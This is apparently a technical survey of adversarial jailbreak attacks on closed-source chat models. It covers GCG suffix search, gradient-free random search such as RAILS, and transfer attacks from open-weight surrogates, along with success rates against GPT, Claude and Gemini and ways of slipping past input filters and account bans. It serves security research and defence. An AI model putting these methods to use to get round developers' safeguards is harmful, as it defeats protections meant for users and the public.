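# Adversarial attacks on closed-source language models without access to weights or gradients

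## What an outsider can see and do to a closed model

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model produce what its developer meant it to withhold. The easiest way to find one is to run the model yourself and compute how each change to the input would affect the output. Outsiders can't do this with the best-known commercial models, including ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google, formerly Bard), because the developers keep the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour, on their own servers. Customers send text through a chat window or a programming interface (API) and get text back. Such models are called closed-source, while models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight. Outsiders have still found attacks on closed-source models, and their methods differ mainly in how much information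 each reply provides.

### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The software around the model picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In practice, people work with the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities, or logprobs), which they can add instead of multiplying.

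Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests after it has learned to predict the next token. They train it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, until a refusal is the most likely continuation of those requests. Suppose a firm has trained its model never to give out a recipe for lemon cake. If the original training text contained such recipes, the model can very likely still produce one. The extra training has made an apology much more probable than a list of ingredients, and an attack tries to make the recipe more probable again.

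Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a jailbreak as an adversarial text input that gets a model to generate harmful content despite its safeguards. People write many jailbreaks by hand, using role play or persuasion spread over a long conversation, and find others by computer search. The standard example of a searched jailbreak is the adversarial suffix, which Zou and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The search alters only a string of tokens that follows the user's request. They call the attack universal if the same suffix makes the model comply with any request placed before it. These suffixes mostly look like gibberish to a human reader.

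### The attacker's problem

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, put the problem in a form that covers images and text alike. Write M for the target model and x for the original input. The attacker looks for a changed input x′ such that

M(x′) ∈ G, subject to x′ ∈ C(x).

G is the set of outputs that count as success, and C(x) is the set of versions of x that the attacker may submit. For a picture, C(x) usually contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small ε. For a suffix attack, it contains every text made up of x followed by at most N tokens. Because a language model picks its tokens partly at random, M(x′) can be in G on one attempt and not on the next, so strictly speaking the attacker maximises the probability that M(x′) is in G.

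In the lemon cake example, anyone can tell whether a reply belongs to G, but "harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando and colleagues point out. Researchers mostly use a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Many of these judges count every reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless.

There is a further difficulty with G, which matters more for an outsider. Membership is a matter of yes or no. An attacker whose first thousand attempts all end in the same apology has learned almost nothing about which of them came close. Search methods therefore replace G with a loss, a number that falls as the model gets nearer to the wanted output. The attacker fixes a target text t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, often just a few words of agreement with which a compliant reply would begin, and computes

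L(x′) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x′, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the input and the target tokens before it. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, use this loss with complete sentences as targets. Its advantage is that it registers small progress. A change of one token may raise the probability of agreement from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, and the visible reply will still be the apology. Somebody who can read the loss keeps that change. Somebody who sees only the text has no reason to.

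### Levels of access

An attacker's options depend on whether they can compute the loss, read it from the model's output, estimate it, or do none of these. An attacker who has the weights can also compute the loss's gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with the input.

| Access | What one query reveals | Where it is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | The loss, and an estimate of how every possible small change to the input would move it | Open-weight models such as Llama, Vicuna and Qwen; no closed-source product |
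| Token probabilities (grey-box) | The loss, or some of the numbers that make it up | Some OpenAI interfaces, with cuts in 2023 and 2024 |
| Text only (black-box) | One reply, picked partly at random | Chat windows; Anthropic's API for Claude |
| Blocked or not blocked | A single yes or no | Any filter that answers with a fixed message |
| No queries at all | Nothing | Every product, including those that the attacker has no account for |

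The entry for OpenAI is based on Hayase and colleagues, who describe the situation up to May 2024. The entry for Claude is based on Zhang and colleagues, who write that security-conscious providers deliberately expose little information. One product can appear at several levels. For example, a company may sell programmers access to probabilities but show only text in its app. An attacker who tests a filter through the app also gets less information from the filter than from the model behind it.

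*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calls the setting in the last row "no-box" and describes a method for it. The attacker builds the attack on another model, then sends the target only the finished version and hopes that it works there too. Someone with query access may also prefer this method, since a single request attracts less attention than ten thousand.

### The model and the system around it

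So far M has stood for a model alone, but a customer of a commercial service always reaches the model through a larger system. The vendor usually puts its own instructions, the system prompt, before the user's text. Safety classifiers, which are separate models that judge whether a text is harmful, may screen the request, the reply or both. Under its account rules, the vendor can also suspend a customer whose requests look like an attack, which ends any search that needs more queries.

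Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, write down the simplest case, a filter that examines requests before the model sees them. The filter computes a risk score s(x′) and compares it with a threshold τ. What the user receives is

R(x′) = a fixed fallback message, if s(x′) > τ; otherwise the model's reply M(x′).

An attack on the system succeeds only if R(x′) is in G. It has to keep the filter's score below the threshold τ and also get the model to comply. These aims can conflict, because a string of gibberish that works well on the model may also raise the filter's score. The vendor cannot lower τ until nothing gets through, because harmless requests would then be blocked too. For this reason, the defender's objective in *SelfGrader* adds the rate of missed attacks to the rate of blocked harmless requests.

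An outsider also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, unless the filter's fallback message has a recognisable wording. This matters because he might respond to a model's refusal by pushing harder, but to a filter's perhaps by making the request look more ordinary. An attacker with a copy of the weights never has this problem, but he is also not attacking the product itself.

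Rando and colleagues complain that vendors also update closed models silently, so researchers often do not know which version they have tested and cannot repeat one another's results. A success rate measured from outside therefore applies to the whole system on a certain date, and it is hard to say how much of that rate is due to the model.

### Where the methods come from

Nearly all of these ideas are older than chat models. They come from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

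Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to a picture x that would make a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l, so that f(x + r) = l, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. They could always find a change too small for the eye to notice. They then fed the altered pictures to other networks, which they had trained separately to read handwritten digits, and many of those failed too. Pictures built against one simple linear classifier fooled a closely related model 87.1% of the time, while for some other pairs the rate was 2%. Still, pictures built against one two-layer network caused 20.3% errors in another, and stronger random noise caused the second network no errors.

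This carrying-over, called transfer, gives an outsider something to work with. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned it into a procedure for attacking a classifier that returns only labels:

1. Collect a small set of inputs (in one experiment, 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad) and ask the target to label them.
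2. Train a substitute model on the labelled set.
3. From each input, take a step in the direction in which the substitute's output changes fastest, which produces a new input near the border between two classes. Have the target label the new inputs too, and retrain.
4. After several rounds, use the gradients of the substitute to build adversarial pictures, and send those to the target.

Six rounds turned the 100 drawings into 6,400 labelled inputs. The resulting substitute classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of the images built using it fooled the target, a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. The success rate rose to 84.24% when the starting set was 150 digits from a standard collection. A substitute therefore doesn't have to be a good copy of the target to be useful in an attack. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports success rates of 96.19% against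 a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, after 800 queries to each. However, the researchers had created the targets on their own accounts, and these were simple by commercial standards. The MetaMind classifier only distinguished between ten digits.

Transfer works much less well when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. This led researchers to attacks that improve step by step using the target's own output. If a classifier returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging a pixel value up and down and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues calculated how many queries this would take for every pixel value in an input to Inception-v3, a well-known image classifier. The input has 268,203 values, each needing two queries, so one estimate of the full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attacker with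 the weights gets the gradient from one pass through the network. Chen and colleagues avoided estimating the full gradient by updating a few pixels at a time.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, found a cheaper estimate. They added whole patterns of random noise u to the picture, subtracted the same patterns, and averaged the patterns weighted by the difference each one made:

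gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ [P(y | x + σu) − P(y | x − σu)] u,

where P(y | x) is the probability of the wanted label y, n the number of patterns and σ their strength. They then withheld more and more information from their own attack on the same network:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
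| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returns only labels, the attack has to estimate a score itself. It adds random noise to the current picture many times and counts how often the model still returns the target label, so each score takes a batch of queries instead of one. The table is the clearest evidence of how much each level of access helps an attacker, at least for pictures. Hiding the probabilities made the attack take more than two hundred times as many queries but barely lowered its success rate. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial image filter. At that rate, the attack would cost under $30 with full probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone.

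Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a different method that needs only the model's final decision. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original picture, such as random noise or a real picture of the class the attacker wants. It then changes the image in random steps along the boundary between right and wrong answers, keeping each step that brings the image closer to the original while the answer stays wrong. On Inception-v3, the final changes to the original were about as small as those made by the best gradient methods of the time.

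### What carried over to text

Transfer attacks carried over to closed language models. Suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on Vicuna, an open-weight model, also worked on GPT-4 and Bard, though rarely on Claude. The main weakness of transfer attacks carried over too. Hayase and colleagues found that transferred suffixes can get a model to comply but cannot make it output a specific sentence. Attacks that read token probabilities and improve with each query also carried over.

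Text lacks the smoothness of images. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but no token lies one per cent of the way from "lemon" to "orange", so nudging an input up and down has no direct equivalent in text. Even for attackers who have the weights, the gradient is a weak guide to which token to swap in, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method of Zou and colleagues, has to combine it with a good deal of trial and error. An outsider who attacks text therefore probably loses less by lacking gradients than one who attacks images.

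Jailbreaks also don't need a limit on the size of the change. Work on images had to require small changes because anyone can turn a cat into a dog by replacing the whole picture. But if a language model is supposed to withhold a lemon-cake recipe, providing it is a breach however the user phrased the question. The Boundary Attack in particular has no purpose here, because it starts from an input that already succeeds and only makes it less conspicuous.

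For image classifiers, automated attacks with full access beat anything a person could devise. For language models, Rando and colleagues judge that human experts are still better than optimisation at finding the worst cases. An outsider who can read only text is therefore less handicapped than the image results suggest, because a written refusal gives a person more information than a bare label. The refusal may include a reason or a partial answer.

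## What gradients contribute to the search for an attack

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues used to generate their adversarial suffixes, needs the target's weights, so an outsider cannot run it on ChatGPT or Claude. But it uses the gradient only to choose which changes to the suffix to try. Several groups have since chosen these changes at random instead, and their results give a fair idea of what an attacker loses without the gradient.

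### One step of GCG

GCG lowers the loss defined earlier, the negative log-probability of a target text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* uses as its target an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is a recipe for lemon cake", in the hope that a model that begins this way will carry on. A full recipe would be a poor target, because a model can comply with many different recipes and a suffix tuned to one of them would be no use for other requests. "Sure" on its own is too short, because a suffix that told the model to tell a joke instead would also make it likely.

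A token is a choice from a list, and choices have no gradient. GCG gets round this with a trick from older work. It writes the token at each position as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The model begins by looking up each token's embedding, the row of numbers that represents the token inside the network. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, looking up a row in a table gives the same result as multiplying the one-hot vector by the table, and a multiplication does have a gradient. That gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary at every position, including all the tokens that are not in the suffix. The entry for token v at position i is

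gᵢ(v) = e(v) · ∇ᵢL,

where e(v) is the embedding of v and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding now at position i. A strongly negative entry predicts that putting v there would lower the loss.

With the default settings of Zou and colleagues, each step goes as follows:

1. Run the model once forwards and once backwards on the current 20-token suffix, which gives all the entries gᵢ(v).
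2. At each position, list the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. This makes a shortlist of 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist and apply each to its own copy of the suffix.
4. Run the model forwards on all 512 copies and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again.

In the published version, the last step accepts the best copy even if it is worse than the suffix it replaces, so the loss can occasionally rise.

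A run of 500 steps computes 500 gradients and 256,000 losses. *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI agents devised new attack algorithms and compared them with 33 existing ones, counts a backward pass as twice the computation of a forward pass. By that count, the gradient accounts for about 0.6% of the computation in each step, so an attacker who has the weights might as well use it, however little it helps.

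### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the first test, the goal was to make the model output an exact harmful sentence. In the second, each method built a separate suffix for each harmful request. In the third, each method built one shared suffix on 25 requests, which the researchers then tried on 100 new ones. Each cell of the table gives the success rate on Vicuna-7B and then on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

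| Method | Exact sentence | Own suffix for each request | Shared suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| PEZ | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 3% / 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% / 3% | 95% / 45% | 98% / 35% |
| GCG | 88% / 57% | 99% / 56% | 98% / 84% |

(One passage of the paper gives 55% instead of 57% for exact sentences on Llama-2.)

All four methods use gradients. GBDA and PEZ depend on them most and achieved almost nothing. They search among continuous stand-ins for tokens, then convert the result into real tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) calls gradient attacks on text brittle because of this conversion. AutoPrompt and GCG use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then measure the true loss of real suffixes. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and uses all 512 checks there, while GCG distributes them over the whole suffix. With the same gradient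 and number of checks, the success rate for exact sentences on Vicuna was 25% for AutoPrompt and 88% for GCG, so the choice of which candidates to check evidently matters a great deal.

On Llama-2, the shared suffix succeeded on 84% of requests not used in the search, while suffixes built for a single request succeeded on 56%. The shared suffix took more computation, because the search scored each candidate on up to 25 requests at once. It may also be harder for a suffix to lower the loss on 25 requests without making the model comply.

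These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because both models date from 2023 and *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists several successors to GCG that change the target text, the starting suffix, the position of the added tokens or the loss. The original GCG work became famous more for the transfer of some suffixes to commercial models than for these figures.

### Why a shortlist helps

Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 in 1,000 of them would lower the loss. The chance that n random tries include at least one helpful swap, when a share p of swaps helps, is

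1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the share of helpful swaps is p = 1/1,000, then n = 512 tries have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If a filter raises that share to 1 in 100, the chance rises to 99.4%. Without the filter, an attacker would need about 5,140 tries for the same chance. When p is small, the number of tries needed is roughly proportional to 1/p, so a filter that makes helpful swaps ten times as common cuts the number of queries needed by about 90%.

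The size of the vocabulary does not affect this calculation. Qwen, an open-weight model with a vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, allows over three million single-token swaps in a 20-token suffix, but if the same share of swaps helps, blind search takes no longer than on a model with a smaller vocabulary.

The filter can also discard most of the helpful swaps and still be well worth using. In the example, there are 640 helpful swaps altogether. If 1 in 100 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps helps, the shortlist contains about 51 of them, so the filter has discarded more than nine-tenths of the helpful swaps.

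Without a filter, the attacker finds no helpful swap in 60% of the rounds, and each time keeps the current suffix and draws another 512 swaps. These rounds lengthen the search but don't by themselves make it fail. It would fail if helpful swaps became so rare that the attacker ran out of money or patience, or the vendor closed the account, before the search succeeded.

### How good the gradient is as a filter

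The gradient describes how the loss responds to a tiny change in an embedding. For a swap of token u for token v it predicts a change of

[e(v) − e(u)] · ∇ᵢL,

and the prediction is reliable only if the two embeddings lie close together. Those of two different words usually don't. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) says that the gradient is "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap, which is why GCG has to check.

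*TAO-Attack* (2026) points out another weakness. The product above can be large because the new embedding lies in the right direction, or merely because it is far away. GCG's ranking doesn't distinguish between the two, so it may place a large step in a partly wrong direction above a smaller, better-aimed one. TAO-Attack gives priority to direction. When *Claudini* tested this ranking without the rest of that attack, it reached an average loss of 3.26, compared with 4.43 for GCG, so part of the gradient's weakness comes from how GCG uses it.

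GCG chooses among candidate swaps by their exact loss, which makes up for a lot of error in the gradient used to filter them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces that gradient with a learned prediction, computed from the model's internal state during an ordinary forward pass, and leaves the rest of GCG the same. This saves the backward pass but doesn't help an outside attacker, who cannot see the internal state either.

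Hayase and colleagues describe each GCG step as a filter followed by a check. Only the filter requires the weights, so anyone who can obtain the loss can do the check. An attacker without the weights can use another model for the filter, as Hayase and colleagues did in their attack on GPT-3.5, or skip the filter.

### Estimating the gradient: images and text

Attackers of image classifiers estimate the missing gradient by finite differences, changing pixels slightly and comparing the scores. Ilyas and colleagues keep the number of queries manageable by using noise patterns that change all the pixels at once. This works because the effects of small changes roughly add up, so the score for one noisy image gives a little information about every pixel.

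Neither part of this carries over to text. The smallest possible change to a text is swapping one whole token, and the resulting difference in loss measures only the effect of that swap. An attacker could measure all 640,000 swaps this way. The measurements would be better than a gradient because they involve no approximation, but a single step would take 2.5 times as many queries as an entire GCG run. Changing all 20 tokens at once does not help either, because it produces a different text, from which the attacker learns very little about what each change would have done alone.

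Some methods try to guide the search without gradients. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes ZOPO, a method for improving ordinary prompts, which samples small changes to the tokens and uses an approximate model of the network's behaviour to estimate where to search next. Most attacks on text have taken the simpler approach of trying swaps and keeping those that work.

A search by swaps also depends more on its starting point. Hayase and colleagues report that the starting text can determine whether an attack on a language model succeeds, whereas the starting point hardly affects the success rate of attacks on image classifiers.

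### Leaving the gradient out

The same paper measures the gradient's contribution most directly. Hayase and colleagues first improved how GCG uses its checks. With 512 checks and 20 positions, the original tries about 26 tokens in each position. Their version tries one replacement in every position, finds the position where the loss fell most, and uses its remaining checks there. They then ran the improved search with and without the gradient. Without it, they drew replacement tokens completely at random. They counted how many queries to the loss each search used to make Vicuna-7B output exact harmful sentences.

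The improved search with gradients needed about half as many queries as the original GCG for the same success rate. Without gradients, it still beat the original by about 30%. If that means 30% fewer queries, the improved search needed about 1.4 times as many queries without gradients as with them. If it means 30% more progress per query, the factor is about 1.5. Both factors are far below the tenfold difference in the illustration above, so the gradient was a weak filter in this experiment. The comparison covers one small model that was easy to attack, and the factor could well be larger elsewhere.

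The main attack in *PAL* (2024) uses a second model to choose promising suffixes, while a simplified version, RAL, draws them at random. RAL cost 40% as much to run and succeeded less often, though it still jailbroke Llama-2-7B in a fair number of cases.

Some evidence points the other way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied a GCG-style attack to a program that classifies files, and found that increasing the number of trials per step beyond a certain point added little, because the gradient had already identified the crucial places. A file classifier is very different from a chat model, but the result shows that gradients may be useful elsewhere even if they are a weak signal in text.

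### RAILS

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) took the gradient-free search furthest. Its method, RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), needs the model's logits, the raw scores from which the model computes token probabilities. RAILS makes 1,024 randomly changed copies of the current suffix, computes the loss of each, moves to the best one and repeats this 400 to 600 times. It also stores every suffix it has tried.

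The usual loss gives credit for every target token that becomes more likely, even if the model would never get that far. If the model is going to open with "I", it makes no difference that "recipe" has become a likely fifth word after "Sure, here is a". RAILS therefore adds a stricter loss. For the k-th target token this is

ℓₖ = C, if the model's own most likely output already departs from the target before token k; otherwise −log p(tₖ | x′, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁),

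with C = 100. The search cannot gain anything on later tokens under this rule until the earlier ones are right. The total loss is nine parts of the strict version to one part of the usual one.

The selection rule is needed because the suffix with the lowest loss doesn't always work. A model can begin with the agreeing phrase and then refuse. Taking the hundred suffixes with the lowest loss doesn't help much, because many of them are near-copies of one another. RAILS takes the 50 with the lowest loss and another 50 from different, randomly chosen moments of the search. It tests them on the model used for the search, has a classifier judge the full replies, and sends up to 20 of the successful suffixes to the target.

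The table gives success rates on open-weight models. The figures for GCG and for PRS, a random search that starts from a long handwritten prompt, come from other papers.

| Target | GCG | PRS | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.9% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9.0% | 95.0% | 92.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.2% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 80.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 78.0% | 87.8% | 100% |

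GCG's 9% made Llama-3 look much safer than it was. But the table overstates RAILS's advantage as a search method, because GCG did not have the selection rule. Nurlanov and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on Llama-2, with 20-token suffixes and 250,000 loss evaluations for each method. The bare random search succeeded 42% of the time (±4 points), GCG 45% (±5), and the complete RAILS 80%. Allowing RAILS only one suffix at the end lowered its rate to 78%, and removing the strict loss lowered it to 77%.

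Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the selection rule, and the new loss, which the paper presents as a key innovation, contributed little. The selection rule is not specific to random search. GCG also produces a quarter of a million candidates in a run, and an attacker with the weights could apply the same rule to them, but the paper does not test this. The experiment does support the claim that random swaps did about as well as swaps chosen with the gradient, for this task and at an equal number of loss evaluations.

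RAILS also needed fewer evaluations than its full budget allowed. On average, it found its first working suffix after 12 rounds (about 12,000 evaluations) for Vicuna, 61 rounds (about 62,000) for Llama-3 and 173 rounds (about 177,000) for Llama-2.

None of this works directly on a product that returns only text. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking, the main limitation of RAILS is that it needs the target's logits and many queries. To attack closed models, Nurlanov and colleagues ran the search on several open-weight models together and sent the finished suffixes to the target. Searching without gradients helps here because losses can be added across models with different vocabularies, whereas GCG's gradients, which have one entry per vocabulary item, cannot simply be added. The best success rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini Pro 1.5 and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo,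 compared with 53.5%, 12.5% and 19.5% for transferred GCG suffixes.

The 22.0% comes from a different set of source models than the other two figures, and the set that did best on GPT-3.5 and Gemini reached only 12.2% on GPT-4. The rates for RAILS are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests that the test had 41 requests, so 22.0% would mean nine successes. The commercial models were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the paper did not study the filters that vendors place around their models.

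### When the gradient is hard to replace

*Claudini* reports much worse results for random search. It gave each method the same amount of computation to find a 15-token suffix that forces a model to output ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. Averaged over five open-weight models, GCG, which uses gradients, ended with a loss of 4.43, while the random search methods PRS and RAILS ended with 12.33 and 13.01. Since the loss is a logarithm, the gap between GCG and RAILS corresponds to a factor of more than 5,000 in probability. The best algorithm that the AI agents devised also uses gradients and reached a loss of 1.85.

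*Claudini* warns that a method with a poor rank here is not necessarily a weak attack. The test removes handwritten prompts and every other aid to jailbreaking, and it scores only the loss, so a rule for choosing among finished suffixes doesn't affect the result. The targets probably matter even more. A chat model often produces "Sure, here is a recipe", and many suffixes will push it to do so, but it would almost never produce ten random tokens. The share of helpful swaps in the earlier arithmetic is therefore likely to be much smaller for random tokens, and a filter helps most when that share is small.

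These results are compatible if gradients matter more for outputs that are harder to elicit. For an ordinary jailbreak of a small model, an attacker without gradients needs perhaps 50% more queries on the figures of Hayase and colleagues, and the RAILS comparison found no measurable difference. For an output that is very hard to elicit, an attack without gradients may need more queries than any realistic budget allows. It is hard to tell from these experiments how far newer commercial models have moved towards the second case, because all of them measured the gradient's value on open-weight models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters.

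All of these searches still need accurate loss values, which they read tens or hundreds of thousands of times. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) uses this dependence to defend image classifiers. It multiplies the classifier's scores by a new random factor at each query, which leaves the winning label unchanged but makes the search misjudge which candidates are better. The false scores disrupt random search as well as gradient estimation. A vendor that keeps its weights secret but reports exact probabilities denies attackers the gradients used in GCG, which are the part they can replace most easily, but still lets them compute the loss they rely on.

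## Transferring attacks from open-weight models

An attacker who cannot read the target's probabilities can instead use a transfer attack, which means searching for a suffix on an open-weight model, the surrogate, and sending it unchanged to the target. For text, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) noted early on that universal attacks, strings of tokens built to mislead a language model on any input, often work on other models too.

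### One suffix for many requests and several surrogates

The best-known transfer attack on chat models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It looks for a single suffix s that lowers a total loss over several surrogates m and several requests xⱼ:

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(xⱼ + s).

Here Lₘ is the usual loss on surrogate m, with a separate agreeing opening as the target text for each request. The attack goes as follows:

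1. Choose surrogates that divide text into the same tokens, so that their gradients have matching entries. Vicuna and Guanaco, both built on Meta's Llama, meet this condition.
2. Start with one request and run GCG, adding up the gradients and the losses over all the surrogates. Limit each gradient to length one before adding it, so that no single model or request dominates the sum.
3. Once the suffix works on the requests in use, add another, up to 25. Zou and colleagues got better results this way than by using all 25 from the start.
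4. Keep the suffix with the lowest total loss, append it to new requests, and send those to the target.

The vendor sees nothing until the attacker sends the finished suffix to the target model, so query limits and account bans do not hinder the search. Searching over many requests and surrogate models makes the suffix less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. For example, a suffix tuned to one model may exploit a quirk of its weights that a second model is unlikely to share. The attack can still work even if the target splits the suffix into quite different tokens from those used in the search.

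### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues ran the search twice on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and once on those two together with Guanaco-7B and Guanaco-13B. They made a fourth prompt by joining the three suffixes, and tried all four on 388 new requests. The table gives success rates as percentages. "Claude-1" is Claude Instant 1, and PaLM-2 is the Google model that Bard used at the time.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
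|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of the four prompts works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

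The last row contains the figures people usually quote, which are for an attacker willing to try four times. (The overview in the same paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.) For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked several replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

Extra attempts help more when the suffixes fail on different requests. On GPT-4, three of the four prompts had success rates of 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes were independent, at least one of the three would work on about 65% of requests. But all four together worked on only 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed and fail on the same requests. On PaLM-2, the same calculation gives 63% for three prompts, and all four together worked on 66.0%, so there the suffixes mostly succeeded on different requests.

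Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but less successful on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. Zou and colleagues explain that GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

The jump on Claude-1 from 2.6% to 37.6% is the most striking effect of the choice of surrogates, but it is hard to interpret. It compares the better of two suffixes with a single suffix from one run, and suffixes from different runs of the same search can differ a lot. Guanaco is also an odd surrogate. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, found that Guanaco-7B complied with 97.31% of harmful requests without any attack, so optimizing a suffix on it can hardly have selected for overcoming refusals. Perhaps the extra models helped only by ruling out suffixes that depended on quirks of Vicuna. The same change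 of surrogates lowered the success rate on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%.

Running the suffix search for longer does not always improve transfer. Zou and colleagues sometimes got better transfer by stopping early, and they warn that 500 steps can overfit the suffix to the surrogates. The attacker cannot detect this from the loss on the surrogates, which continues to fall while the suffix gets worse on the target.

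### How universal the suffixes are

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the sets of surrogates that had worked best in the original 2023 study and tested the suffixes on 13 open-weight models. They used a more varied set of requests and measured how much a suffix raised the success rate over that of the bare request. A classifier judged the replies, whereas the original study had looked for typical refusal phrases.

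On average, the suffixes did not make attacks more successful on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. This is a strong negative result because the test reused the 25 requests from the search, which favours the attacker. The suffixes did transfer to some other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat. Meade and colleagues think the target's safety training explains the difference. Llama-2-Chat, Gemma and Starling had gone through preference optimisation, which adjusts a model according to ratings or comparisons of its replies. Models that had only learned to imitate sample conversations refused direct requests nearly as reliably, but suffixes overcame their refusals much more easily.

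Suffixes built on the better-trained models did not transfer to other better-trained models, even within a family. Those built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. But many of these suffixes had little to transfer, because they hardly worked even on the models they were built on. Suffixes built on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised the success rate on that model by only 4 points, and when the search used both Llama-2 models, two of the three suffixes worked on neither.

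The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also say that suffixes that work on well-trained models may well exist, but that GCG doesn't find them reliably. However, GPT-3.5 doesn't fit their explanation well, because OpenAI had also trained it on human preferences and it was still the easiest commercial target.

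### The distillation hypothesis

Zou and colleagues suggested a possible reason for that. Vicuna's makers trained it on replies from ChatGPT, which makes it in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5, a student trained to imitate a teacher. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between teacher and student than between unrelated models. The high success rate on GPT-3.5 might therefore reflect Vicuna's training on ChatGPT replies more than how well attacks transfer to closed models in general. The paper proposes testing this by distilling a student from Claude or GPT-4 and seeing whether attacks on the teacher improve.

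The paper's own table gives the hypothesis only mixed support. The better suffix built on Vicuna alone succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 34.5% to GPT-4 and 31.7% to PaLM-2. The rate for GPT-3.5 should stand out if descent from that model were decisive, but it does so only in the rows that add Guanaco, join suffixes or allow several attempts.

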